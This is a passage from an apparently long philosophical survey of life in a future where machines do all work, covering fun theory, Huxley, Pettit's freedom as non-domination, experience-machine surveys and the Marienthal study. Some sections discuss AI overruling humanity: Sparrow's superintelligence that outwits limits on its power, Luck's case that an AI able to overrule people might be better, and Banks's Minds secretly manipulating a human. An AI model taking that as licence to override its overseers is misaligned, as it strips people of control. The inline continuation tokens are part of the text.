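Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. Success in weightlifting depends mostly on biology and training, and the sport is exciting partly because nobody fully understands either. An unknown lifter may turn out to have a rare talent, or a coach may find a better method. If a computer could read a person's genes, prescribe the perfect training and predict exactly how much they would lift in a year's time, only a few people would have any chance of winning. They would compete to follow their programmes most exactly, so a lifter who missed a session for his mother's funeral would lose the gold medal to one who had missed none.

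Team games would be harder to predict. The computer might calculate that the Boston Red Sox had a 78.6 per cent chance of winning, but the result would still depend on unpredictable things like gusts of wind. Technology could spoil these games too, if players had engineered or artificial bodies and the richest could buy the best. Officials would have to keep everyone under close surveillance and would struggle even to define an unfair advantage.

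Alexander's objection is more damaging to contests than to the activity itself. If a woman knows that she will lift 100 kilograms after two years of training, she still has to do the training and make the lift, so she still has an obstacle to overcome by Suits's definition. But she loses the hope of surprising herself, and spectators lose their reason to watch. She could refuse to look at the prediction, as people avoid hearing the score before they watch a match, but not everyone has the self-control.

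He raises a similar problem for religion. If superhuman intelligence established which religion was true and exactly what each act of worship achieved, going to church might feel like an administrative chore.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom briefly suggests that people could set aside zones where the machines don't operate, and this is the idea Alexander likes best. If a climber fell into a crevasse there, nobody would teleport her back to bed, and she might die. That real risk may be what an artificial purpose was missing.

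The problem arises if she lies injured and shouts that she has changed her mind. If she has agreed on a password that will bring help, she was never in quite the danger she wanted, but without one, somebody who could easily save her has to let her die. Alexander isn't sure whether such places should be legal, and remarks that people would at least still have politics, because they would argue about questions like this.

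He then imagines more extreme versions, in which people might join villages where they would go hungry if the corn failed, have the machines erase what they know about weightlifting, or live for a century as Napoleon with no memory of having chosen to. The zones are like the ban in Suits's parable, except that the people who enter them know the hardship is optional. Someone who lives as Napoleon and has forgotten choosing to is in the same position as someone in the experience machine. He also isn't playing a game by Suits's 1973 definition, which requires players to accept the rules knowingly.

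### Fun theory

Yudkowsky proposed a different design in a series of essays from 2008 and 2009. He called the subject "fun theory", the study of what would make a life worth living once people could have almost any life they liked. In his design, machines would leave people real challenges instead of solving every problem and then handing out puzzles, and people would become more capable so that they could take on harder challenges.

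Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky discusses Peer, an Egan character who is content to carve chair legs, and complains that Peer has nothing important left to learn from carving them. Noughts and crosses is fun for a child of five, but by eight she has usually worked out how never to lose. Chess can then interest her for the rest of her life. If she became much more intelligent, she might exhaust chess too, but she would also be able to enjoy games and problems that she can't understand now. Yudkowsky therefore wants people's minds to grow as they use up what is interesting at their present level, though not so quickly that they lose touch with who they were.

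Yudkowsky also worries that people would be overshadowed by more intelligent minds. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, people live in great comfort among artificial Minds that are far more intelligent than they are and make most of the important decisions. Yudkowsky thought this left humans with a minor role in their own story.

His design can't simply be added to the scenario, because it would require limiting what the machines do. If they answer every research question, people can have scientific challenges only by not looking at the answers. To leave people real challenges, somebody would have to stop the machines from finding or revealing certain answers. People might happily accept that for a branch of pure mathematics, but hardly anyone would want it for malaria research.

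This creates a dilemma for fun theory. If failure does no harm, a reserved problem is close to one of Suits's games, except that a law, not a private rule, keeps the machines out. If failure does cause harm, other people may suffer so that someone can have a worthwhile challenge. Challenges that mainly endanger the person who accepts them, such as crossing an ocean alone, are the easiest to justify. Raising people's abilities would help them meet harder challenges of this kind, but it would also bring the risks that put Danaher off the cyborg utopia.

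### Whose idea of a good life

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed *Deep Utopia* on his blog Overcoming Bias and found it hard to care about Bostrom's question. He thinks it quite unlikely that creatures like us will stay rich, peaceful and in full control of a world with far more capable beings in it. If such beings exist, he is more interested in what they will do.

Hanson also thinks Bostrom has designed a utopia for people like Bostrom, whom he describes as leftist academics in rich Western societies. Many people in the past would have wanted little of it. Bostrom says hardly anything about honour, the pleasure of hearing defeated enemies lament, or having as many descendants as there are stars in the sky. Hanson compares him to people in the Soviet Union who expected aliens to be communists because aliens would be very intelligent. He argues that the values of one time and place are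 a poor guide to what people will want in the distant future.

Appreciating literature with Harold Bloom's skill does look like a professor's idea of heaven. Games are less open to this criticism, because people in very different societies have played them, including ones that prized honour and conquest. A comfortable future could also directly meet some older wishes, such as having as many descendants as there are stars in the sky. One comment on Hanson's post says that only about 5,000 stars are visible at night. If a man and each of his descendants had four children, he would have more than 5,000 descendants within six generations.

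But a conqueror who wants his enemies to lose everything won't be content with beating them at chess, and no utopia could give him what he wants without ruining someone else's life.

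## The objection that people kept in comfort would not be free

People would have games and chosen projects to occupy them, but they would still depend on someone else for their food, houses and medicine. Some critics think this dependence is wrong however pleasant the life is, because whoever provides these things could take them away at will.

### Huxley's Controller and the Savage

The best-known version of the objection comes in an argument between two men in Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). Mustapha Mond is the World Controller for Western Europe. John, known as the Savage, grew up outside Mond's civilisation, in an Indian pueblo. Mond's subjects are healthy, safe and content. The state conditions them from before birth to like the rank and work it has chosen for them, and the drug soma removes any distress that remains.

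In Huxley's novel, Mond admits that his government gave up great art, religion and most of science to achieve this. The Savage answers that he wants God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin rather than comfort. Mond replies that he is claiming "the right to be unhappy", along with the rights to grow old, go hungry and catch typhoid, and the Savage says he claims them all.

Mond's list is clever but slightly unfair. A patient can insist on her right to refuse an operation without wanting to be ill, and certainly without wanting other people to go without surgery. The Savage also thinks hardship is good for people, and complains that people in Mond's world get things too easily, but his claim to a right of refusal doesn't depend on that.

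According to Human Progress' *The Psychology of an AI Utopia* (2026), pleasure and conditioning, not force, oppress people in *Brave New World*. That is mostly true, but Mond also bans Shakespeare and exiles dissenters to remote islands. When Bernard Marx panics about being exiled, three footmen carry him off to be drugged.

Mond restricts science, whereas in the scenario machines continue to make discoveries. He was once a physicist, and he calls the official science a cookery book that nobody may add to without permission. His government could synthesise all its food, but it keeps a third of the population on the land because farming takes longer, and it refuses to use thousands of labour-saving inventions. Mond justifies these policies with an experiment in which all of Ireland worked a four-hour day, and people merely grew restless and took more soma. Huxley invented the experiment, so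 it is not evidence about real leisure.

In the scenario, machines do the research that Mond forbids, and people can read the results. The machines also do the dull work for which Mond's state breeds its lower castes. Mond says a society of only Alphas, the highest caste, would collapse, and cites a trial on Cyprus in which 22,000 of them had a civil war within six years. But those Alphas had schemed to avoid the low-grade jobs, which machines would do in the scenario.

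Other parts of Huxley's criticism still apply even if machines make the discoveries. Mond restricts science because any discovery might unsettle people. A provider with the same priority could let machines discover everything and then hide whatever might upset anyone, and people who took no part in the research would struggle to notice what was missing. Automating science also would not give Mond's subjects a way to dismiss him, or stop his state from deciding what they will want before they are old enough to object.

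### Tocqueville's guardians and Nietzsche's last man

Nearly a century before Huxley, the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville feared that democracies might reach a similar condition without hatcheries or drugs. In *Democracy in America*, he described a mild and all-powerful government that would look after its citizens' security, needs and pleasures. He compared it to a parent, except that it would try to keep its citizens in "perpetual childhood" instead of preparing them for adulthood.

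Tocqueville admitted that an elected government of this kind would be much better than an unelected one, but he didn't think elections would solve the problem. Citizens would console themselves that they had chosen their guardians, then go back to depending on them. If they never managed their own affairs, they would gradually lose the ability to think and act for themselves, and eventually the ability to choose good rulers. He was therefore inclined to think that freedom was more necessary in small matters than in great ones.

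Machines that provided everything could easily take over small matters, such as what to cook or how to settle a quarrel with a neighbour. It is less clear whether people would then lose the ability to govern themselves. Modern welfare states provide far more than any government of Tocqueville's time, and their citizens still vote governments out. But most of those citizens have jobs, where they practise making decisions and dealing with people they disagree with. Tocqueville recommended local assemblies, voluntary associations, independent courts and a free press as protections, and people without jobs would have time to take part in the assemblies and associations.

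In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), Nietzsche imagined comfortable people with no guardians. His prophet Zarathustra warns a crowd about the "last human being", better known as the last man, who has his little pleasures, looks after his health and works only for entertainment. Among last men, nobody wants to rule or obey. Zarathustra means the description as an insult, but the crowd begs him to make them into last men.

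Nietzsche despises the last men because they no longer want anything greater than contentment. They blink when they ask what a star is, and they might not care enough to listen if a research machine told them. He isn't really complaining that they are unfree, since nobody keeps them in comfort. Readers who don't share his hope for a higher kind of human being may find the last men fairly harmless, since they quarrel little and make up quickly. More disturbingly, anyone who feels differently goes to the insane asylum voluntarily, so even the dissenters have come to regard their dissent as an illness.

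### Freedom as non-domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom makes the objection more precise. In his view, people are free when nobody dominates them. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, cites Pettit's definition that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the choices open to the other. By this definition, the objection applies even if the provider is kind and has done nothing to shape what people want.

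Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the other's interests, as the other understands them. A kind slave owner therefore dominates his slaves even if he never gives them an order. A government can collect taxes without dominating its citizens if they can effectively challenge its decisions. This view differs from the more familiar idea of negative liberty, in which people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want.

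Suppose that a company's machines supply a woman with her house, food and medicine, and that the company has never refused her anything. She is thinking of publishing an article that attacks it. If the company could cut her off whenever it liked, it could take away her home for publishing the article. On Pettit's theory, the company already dominates her, even if it would never punish her. But suppose that the law guarantees her supplies, an independent court enforces the law, and citizens can remove officials who ignore it. She is just as comfortable, but the company no longer has that power over her. So comfort is compatible with freedom as Pettit understands it, provided nobody can take the comfort away at will.

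Pettit suggests checking for domination by asking whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. If the woman tones down her article to stay on good terms with the company, she fails this "eyeball test".

Sparrow thinks no such legal protection would work against a superintelligent machine. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He argues that citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but they couldn't overthrow a machine that outwitted every attempt to limit its power. Even a machine that never wanted to harm people would still dominate them. Sparrow thinks people would be free only if the machine were *unable* to want to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could build such a machine.

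His argument doesn't apply to every version of the scenario, because machines could do the research and production without ruling. If people kept control of the machines, the danger would come from whichever people had it. How everyone else might lose political power is a practical question, separate from whether kind masters would be acceptable.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) answers that people kept in comfort might still be free. God could also interfere in our choices, and we couldn't prevent it, so Sparrow's reasoning implies that we should hope God doesn't exist. Luck thinks we should want as much freedom as possible while leaving a suitable agent able to stop us from doing wrong. He imagines a decadent humanity that decides to attack alien civilisations to protect its luxury, and argues that an AI that could overrule humanity would be better, all things considered, than one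 that couldn't. He adds that parents dominate their children, and that removing this power would deprive children of care and intimacy.

The alien example is a good reason to let someone stop people from harming others, but not to let a company evict a woman for writing an article. The comparison with parents is also limited, because parents are supposed to give up their power as their children grow up, but Tocqueville's guardians never do. Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children in this respect, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be a suitable agent.

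### From agents to recipients

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher worries less about who has power over people than about whether they would still use their own abilities. A moral agent can act on moral reasons and take responsibility for the result. A moral patient can be helped or harmed, but doesn't set and pursue its own moral goals. Adults are both, and Danaher doesn't think machines could change that. He predicts that automation would make people behave less like agents and more like patients, because agency weakens without exercise.

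Danaher expects people to lose agency at work, in government and in private life. An official who stops someone's welfare payments because an algorithm suspects fraud, without understanding why, is only approving the algorithm's decision. At home, people may let machines choose their partners and prompt them to exercise. Danaher calls a basic income "agency-denying" in some ways, because people receive it instead of earning it by producing something of value. He accepts that work can also suppress agency, and that losing a job could free someone for more important things, provided that machines haven't taken those over too.

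Domination, which is Pettit's problem, and passivity, which is Danaher's, can occur separately. A pensioner with a secure legal right to her income may have no master and still do very little. A slave who runs his owner's business makes difficult decisions all day, but his owner still dominates him. Better laws might therefore protect people in the scenario from domination without making them less passive.

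Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, objects that Danaher shows only that people would be tempted to rely on machines too much, not that most would give in. Many readers refuse Nozick's experience machine because they want to run their own lives, and Chan thinks they might refuse excessive help for the same reason. He admits that they might still give in when the time came. Nozick's case also differs because it offers one dramatic choice, whereas people accept help a little at a time. Someone who lets a machine plan her route, then her meals, then her friendships may never have to decide whether to run her own life.

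Danaher argues that agency is valuable because it is central to virtue ethics and liberal democracy. Its decline would therefore be a profound change, but a hedonist could still ask whether anyone would be worse off.

### The hedonist reply

A hedonist values freedom only for what it brings, which is usually a great deal, since most people know their own tastes and hate being ordered about. People who live at somebody else's mercy also tend to worry. But if people in the scenario didn't worry, a hedonist would object to their dependence only because the provider might turn on them.

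That risk can go into the sum. On the invented scale from earlier, a woman who lives for 80 years at an average of 4 has a total of 320. If the provider cut her off at 40, and the rest of her life averaged −2, her total would be 160 − 80 = 80, which is 240 lower. A 1 per cent chance of this lowers her expected total by 2.4 units, so raising her yearly average by 0.03 would make up for it. If the chance were zero, her dependence would not lower her total at all. Pettit would say that the provider dominates her just as much in either case, because its power is the same.

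People who still feel that something is wrong when the chance is zero may be right, or they may be unable to imagine a perfectly reliable master. Silverstein's explanation of why people hate deception could also apply here. Dependence has often ended badly, so people may have learned to dislike it even when it is safe. In practice, nobody could be sure that the chance was zero, so even a strict hedonist would have a reason to want courts and other limits on the provider.

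### Banks's Culture

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are a more cheerful answer to Huxley. Artificial intelligences called Minds run almost everything, nobody has to work, and there is no money. People can move to another ship or artificial world, or leave the Culture. When the Culture goes to war in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), a large group that opposes the war breaks away.

People in the Culture argue with the Minds and tease them, so they seem to pass Pettit's eyeball test, but the Minds could still overrule any of them. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails Gurgeh, a champion player, into entering a contest in a distant empire. He never learns that the drone was working for the Culture, which was using him to bring the empire down. By Pettit's definition, the Minds dominate even people who have left the Culture, since no human could resist them. One could conclude that Banks's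 characters are less free than they feel, or that Pettit's definition is too strict. Banks's novels make such a society attractive, but he chose to make the Minds nearly always kind, so the novels aren't evidence that real machines would be.

### Consent and the right to leave

If people accept their comfort freely and can leave whenever they like, it is hard to see how the provider has wronged them. A right to leave also reduces the provider's power, because people who can easily switch to another provider have nothing to fear except the trouble of moving. But they need somewhere to go that the first provider doesn't control, and a way to live there. If the only alternative is a forest, the right to leave is of little use to someone who has never grown food.

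The islands in Huxley's *Brave New World* show that a society can have an exit without giving people the right to use it. Mond calls exile there a reward, because the islands hold the most interesting people in the world, but Bernard weeps and begs to stay. When the Savage later asks to go, Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment.

If Huxley's Mond opened the islands to everyone, hardly anybody would leave, because the state has taught them to hate solitude and, in Mond's words, "they never want what they can't get". Their staying would show that the conditioning had worked, but not that they had consented in any sense that excused it.

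Other people shape everyone's wants. A child who grows up among musicians, for example, often wants to play. That influence therefore can't be the test of whether someone is free. It makes more sense to ask whether people's upbringing left them able to judge it and reject it.

Two hypothetical towns are equally comfortable, and each has 1,000 young adults. In the first, machines have raised the children on stories about the misery outside and taught them no practical skills. The gates are open, but nobody leaves. In the second, everyone spends a year in a settlement where people do their own work. They learn to live there and make friends, and after the year 50 stay and 950 go home. More people choose comfort in the first town, but the choice of the 950 is much better evidence of consent.

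Asking people whether they approve of their upbringing wouldn't be enough, because the provider may have taught them to approve. Young adults in the first town might be sincerely grateful for the stories. An outsider would have to find out how the machines had raised them and what the machines had left out.

Even in the second town, the 950 would be free in Pettit's sense only if the provider couldn't close the settlement or punish people for moving there. After twenty years of comfort, they might also forget how to live without the machines, so they would need chances to go back and practise.

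## Whether judgments about the experience machine can be trusted

People who grow up in comfort may choose it mainly because they know nothing else. A similar doubt applies to people who refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. If they refuse because contact with reality is good for them, hedonism is false. But they may refuse because they are used to their own lives, or because they don't really believe the machine would work. In that case their refusal is weak evidence about what makes a life go well.

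From 1974 until about 2010, most philosophers took the refusal at face value. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) cites more than two dozen who treated the thought experiment as a decisive argument. Since about 2010, he and others have used surveys to find out why people refuse.

### Four suspected distortions

Status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, has received the most attention as a possible source of error in judgments about the experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which students who filled in a survey received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. They could swap for free, and about half should have done so if only their tastes had mattered, but only about 10 per cent did. In another study, some electricity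 customers had a reliable, expensive supply and others had a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60 per cent of each group preferred what they already had, and only 6 per cent wanted what the other group had.

People seem to count a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Suppose that, on the invented scale from earlier, a woman's life averages 3 and a machine offers her 5. She would gain 2 by switching. But if she doubles the value of everything she gives up, she weighs a loss of 6 against a gain of 5 and stays where she is. If her present life turned out to be inside a machine and reality offered her the 5, she would make the same mistake and stay in the machine. Doubling can't explain every refusal, though, because she would still accept a machine that offered 8, and Nozick's machine is supposed to be very good.

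As Rawlette suspected, people may also fear that the machine will fail. Weijers thinks we judge strange cases partly by unconsciously matching them to the most similar things we have experienced, and everyone has seen machines break down. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, 34 per cent of those who refused the machine in Weijers's 2014 study rejected some part of the scenario in this way.

A third group of reasons concerns duties to others. One of Weijers's respondents wrote, "I can't because I have responsibilities to others", even though Nozick stipulated that everyone could plug in.

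People may also distrust whoever runs the machine. Nozick's later version has friendly aliens in charge, but many readers have since seen *The Matrix*, in which machines enslave humanity and hide this behind a simulated world. Weijers counted about 10 per cent of refusals as overreactions, including some from people who found the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that Nozick gave artificiality as a reason to stay out of the machine. It is unfair to count that reason as a bias before deciding whether artificiality is bad for people.

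### Asking people to imagine that they are already inside

The legal scholar Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 that philosophers should reverse the choice and ask whether people already in an experience machine would leave it. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked American undergraduates this question. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up and explains that your whole life so far has been a program in an experience machine. You can stay connected or go back to reality.

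De Brigard varied what three groups of 24 students were told about what reality would be like. Of those told nothing about it, 54 per cent chose reality, compared with 13 per cent of those told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison and 50 per cent of those told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

These groups were small. In a group of 24, the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student. Weijers also points out that De Brigard did not ask his students Nozick's original question, so we don't know how many of them would have refused to enter. The prison result, the only one the Internet Encyclopedia gives, is the least informative, because a hedonist would prefer a pleasant illusion to a prison cell, but so might someone who valued reality a great deal.

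The Monaco result is harder to explain. Those students would have gained wealth as well as contact with the real world by leaving, so a hedonist and Nozick would probably both have advised it, yet half of them stayed. De Brigard argued that people don't want to abandon the life they know, whether or not it is real, and concluded that refusing Nozick's machine isn't evidence that they value contact with reality. De Brigard (2025) makes the same case in *Reality Doesn't Matter* and adds that people may refuse because they dislike risk.

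The philosopher Basil Smith repeated a version of the experiment in two countries with a more varied group of people. He found that 71 per cent would stay in the machine, compared with 59 per cent of students in De Brigard's most similar version. But Smith also thought the reversed choice was unfair, because people who left would lose all their relationships. A student who woke up rich in Monaco would never again see anyone she loves, and she isn't obviously being irrational if she stays for that reason.

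Weijers later tested this idea on American adults recruited online and reported the results in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), a set of workshop slides that no journal has reviewed. He described a machine that offers a more enjoyable life, free of illness, with improved copies of the user's favourite people. Of 140 people, 42 per cent said that entering permanently would be best for them. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, so they would lose contact with them whether or not they entered. In that group, 68 per cent said they should enter.

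Many people who refuse to enter the machine may therefore be staying out for their family and friends. This only partly helps hedonists. The machine would give someone a delightful copy of their sister, so a person who stays out to keep their actual sister still wants something real.

The slides also suggest that people who were interested in virtual reality, or had recently felt depressed, were more willing to enter. Weijers warns that he checked many traits without correcting for the number of checks, so some of these links may be due to chance.

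### Choosing for Boris

In his 2014 study, Weijers tried to remove the distortions step by step. He surveyed first-year philosophy and marketing students in August 2012. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original story, 66 (84 per cent) chose reality.

The version Weijers thought least biased is about a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers told students to ignore the effects on Boris's family and society, to assume that the machines always work, and to say what would be best for Boris himself. Of about 80 students, 54.5 per cent chose the machine.

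In Weijers's slides, clearing distractions out of Nozick's story raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added 12 points, and dividing the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality added another 12. The last change deals directly with attachment to the present state, and asking about a stranger may partly do so too. On these figures, attachment explains between 30 and 60 per cent of the total increase. This share might have been different if Weijers had made the changes in another order.

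About 45 per cent of students still chose reality for Boris, even though the machine offered him a much more enjoyable life. In a sample of this size, chance could move the result by about 11 points either way, so we can't be sure which option most such students would choose. Weijers concluded that the Boris story gives no strong evidence for or against theories in which only experiences matter.

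In an earlier version of the survey, from 2011, people in the machine really made their own decisions, whereas in the later version they only felt as if they did. In 2011, 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) chose the machine, about 6 points more than in the later version. The gap may mean nothing, because the two groups of students were different, but it is in the direction one would expect if people mind a machine less when it lets them choose for themselves.

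### When both lives are equally happy

The students who sent Boris into the machine may have thought reality was good for him but that the extra pleasure mattered more. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, tested this by changing the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose the real life for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

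The survey had no box for saying that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, this severely undermines the result. Cosker-Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and that people who didn't care would have split about evenly between the boxes. But they might not have split evenly, because someone who is almost sure of hedonism would still choose reality if they lost nothing by it (the freebie problem). The respondents' explanations are better evidence, since most respondents said that reality matters in itself.

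Both Boris surveys fit the view that reality is worth something but enough extra pleasure can outweigh it. If a woman would choose reality when both lives average 3 units of pleasure a year, but the machine when it averages 5, a year of reality is worth between 0 and 2 units to her. Researchers could narrow this range by raising the machine's pleasure a little at a time until people switched.

Cosker-Rowland interprets De Brigard's results in the same way, because far more students left the machine for Monaco than for prison. But if the students cared only about pleasure and reality, nearly all of them should have left for Monaco. Half of them stayed, and we still need attachment to the life or the people they knew to explain why.

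### Pills and constant bliss

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) asked people about a version of Nozick's machine and about pills, which are less strange than a tank. They found that 29 per cent were willing to enter the machine, 53 per cent would take a pill that gave pleasurable experiences, and 89 per cent would take a pill that improved their overall functioning.

The Internet Encyclopedia points out that the experience pill, like amphetamines or cocaine, changes how people feel without changing what they see and hear. Someone who takes the pill stays in contact with the world, so the survey's question differs from Nozick's.

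In 2021, Kelly Inglis described a machine that provides a constant high, like that of heroin, with no simulated world, and imagined every sentient being plugged into it. When she asked people at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve, only 5.3 per cent said yes. Inglis took this as evidence against hedonism. But people may reject such a future on moral grounds, or because it disgusts them, without thinking it would be bad for those living in it.

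Acceptance therefore rises from 5.3 per cent for constant bliss to 29 per cent for the simulation, 53 per cent for the experience pill and 89 per cent for the functioning pill. People object less to options that keep them in closer contact with the real world, as Nozick would expect. But those options are also more familiar and less invasive, and the functioning pill makes people better at things they already want to do. The surveys can't separate these explanations. If contact with the world does matter, people should object least to the mildest variant of the scenario, in which they live comfortably among real friends, but these surveys didn't test that variant.

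They also didn't ask about comfort that people know comes from AI. ScienceBlog's *People Prefer Human Empathy Over AI, Even When Identical* reports nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants on a related question. People found the same sympathetic message less supportive and less emotionally satisfying when they believed an AI had written it. In Nozick's tank this wouldn't matter, because the user doesn't know the machine is there. In the scenario, people would usually know which of their companions were machines. That knowledge would make the company less pleasant, so even a hedonist would have to count the loss. People who had grown up with such companions might react differently.

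### Whether philosophers judge better

A defender of Nozick could dismiss the surveys by arguing that students and online volunteers have no practice at thought experiments, whereas philosophers know how to set irrelevant worries aside. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested this by presenting several versions of the machine to philosophers and lay people.

The Internet Encyclopedia reports that the philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the thought experiment and were only slightly more consistent than the lay people. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the lay people either rejected part of the story or added something to it. One philosopher, for example, chose reality because a girlfriend would be sad.

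Löhr notes that in earlier surveys, some people who refused the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. This needn't mean that lay people are biased, though others have taken it as evidence that they are. A happily married woman, for example, might reasonably think she has more to lose than a stranger does. Philosophers may themselves be biased, since many learned from textbooks that the right answer is to refuse.

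### What a survey can and cannot establish

Silverstein's distinction between what people want and what is good for them would apply even if everyone refused the machine. Nozick's supporters must also claim that the value of reality best explains why people refuse. A survey can weaken that claim by showing that something else explains much of the refusal. It can also show that fewer people share the judgment against the machine than philosophers assumed. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes hedonists who use survey results in this second way, arguing that there is no widespread preference for reality and that any argument assuming one must fail.

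This doesn't show that hedonism is true. If 54.5 per cent support for the machine proved hedonism, then 84 per cent opposition to the machine would already have refuted it. Philosophers who find it obvious that plugging in wouldn't be best for a person can go on thinking so. But they can no longer support that judgment by saying that nearly everyone shares it in every version of the case, and they have to explain why their judgment is more reliable than other people's.

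Surveys about ordinary lives also give hedonists some support. In *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) found that whether people describe someone as "happy" or "doing well", or as having a "good life", depends far more on that person's state of mind than on outside conditions. But this finding is about how people use words, and outside conditions could still matter.

Smith doubts that any survey could work, because people filling in a form can't put themselves in the position of someone who really faces the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia replies that calm people may judge better than frightened ones. That seems right for judging which life is better, but Smith has the stronger point about what people would actually do if offered the machine.

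### People born into the scenario

Someone born into the scenario would be familiar only with the comfortable life. If De Brigard's students are any guide, many people in her position would refuse to leave it even for something better, partly because they prefer what is familiar, as we do when we refuse to enter. Their contentment would still count as pleasure, but their refusal to leave would be no better evidence about which life is best than our refusal to enter.

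Weijers's 2013 paper includes a story that applies to people born into a simulation. A philosopher at a conference learns that he is living in an experience machine and takes a pill that lets him visit reality, which is much like the world he knows but a little duller. Nearly all his friends and relatives either don't exist or are in machines too. His father is there, but after a few conversations he realises that this isn't the man he knows as Dad. When Weijers presented the story informally, far more people chose the machine than with Nozick's version.

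A woman born into ordinary comfort would have different reasons to stay. Her friends and her father are real, so wanting to be near them isn't a bias. She would be choosing between a life in which nobody needs her work and one in which somebody does, not between illusion and reality, and we can learn little about that choice from the experiments on the machine.

Researchers could measure the effect of attachment by offering the same choice to people raised in comfort and people raised in a working community. This is a form of Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test. Suppose that 90 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second chose comfort. Their upbringing would then make a difference of 50 percentage points. If attachment shifted both groups equally towards the life they knew, about 65 per cent would choose comfort without it. If the figures were 90 and 10 per cent, the same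 calculation would give 50 per cent, and the choices would favour neither life.

Friends and families would have to be able to move together, or the test would partly measure loyalty. The earlier example of the town whose young adults spend a year in a settlement has the same problem. The 950 who went home may have preferred comfort, but they were also going back to their parents.

The test would become impossible once everyone grew up in comfort, because nobody who had lived any other way would be left to ask. Mill held that only people who have experienced two pleasures can judge between them. Neither people today nor people born into the scenario would meet that standard, because each group would know only one of the two lives.

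## What is known about lives without needed work and about lasting pleasure

Nobody has yet lived in a society that needs no human work, so researchers can only study people whose lives are similar in some respects. The Economist suggests aristocrats, monastics, athletes and the retired. Most of the evidence comes from the unemployed, pensioners and people who receive money without working for it. They all live among others who still have jobs, which affects their social standing and their opinion of themselves.

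### An unemployed village

Marienthal, in Lower Austria, had about 1,500 inhabitants and depended on a single textile factory. The psychologist Paul Lazarsfeld reported in *An unemployed village* (1932) that three years after the factory closed, all but eighty of the inhabitants had no work. In *Marienthal* (1933), the full account of his team's research, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel argued that long unemployment makes people too apathetic to use even the few opportunities they still have.

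Ten psychologists got to know the villagers by handing out clothes at Christmas and running sewing and gymnastics classes. According to Migrant Knowledge (2020), the team collected records on 478 families, time sheets from 80 people and meal records from 40 families.

The villagers had far more free time than before and did less with it. They borrowed half as many books from the free library. They stopped reading newspapers, even free ones, and left political organisations that no longer charged them a subscription. Many became unpunctual and couldn't say how they had spent the day.

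They also wanted less. The team found that Marienthal's children asked for Christmas presents worth 1.50 schillings on average, compared with 4 schillings for children in villages with less unemployment. Lazarsfeld called the adults' attitude resignation, and thought people felt their hardship less because their wants had shrunk along with their incomes. This is a real example of a problem for desire theory, since few people would say that a child's life goes better because he has learned to ask for a smaller present.

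But the villagers were also very poor, as people in the scenario would not be. They lived on about one schilling a day, and half of their suppers consisted of coffee and a little bread. Lazarsfeld sorted them by attitude and found that morale closely followed income:

| Attitude | Share of villagers | Average monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken (still making plans) | 14% | 34 schillings |
| Resigned | 47% | 30 schillings |
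| Broken | 39% | 23 schillings |

Nearly everyone in the village had lost their work, so money probably explains much of the difference in morale. Morale may also have affected income, because energetic people could have found more ways to bring money in. The team's politics might have influenced who they counted as broken, though it can't have changed the number of library loans. Clavey (2019) traces the study to debates among Austrian Marxists about the future of the working class.

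Jahoda later attributed the apathy to the loss of what a job provides besides pay: a timetable, company, shared goals, an identity and regular activity. If she is right, people in the scenario would need clubs, classes or teams to provide these things instead. The psychologists' sewing class was especially popular with the women of Marienthal, so at least some villagers welcomed organised activity. The psychologist David Fryer objected that unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose control over their lives, in which case a secure income might do more good than classes.

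### Retiring from unemployment

Unemployed people in rich countries suffer less poverty than the villagers did, but they report being much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs. Lost income doesn't explain the whole difference. In *Changing Identity*, the economists Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) looked for the rest of the explanation by studying what happens when unemployed people retire. They still have no work and their days hardly change, but nobody expects them to have a job any more.

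The study used a German survey in which the same people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 each year from 1984 to 2009. Among the 696 people who retired after at least two years of unemployment, the average rating rose from 6.12 to 6.47. Among people who retired from jobs, it stayed at about 7.2.

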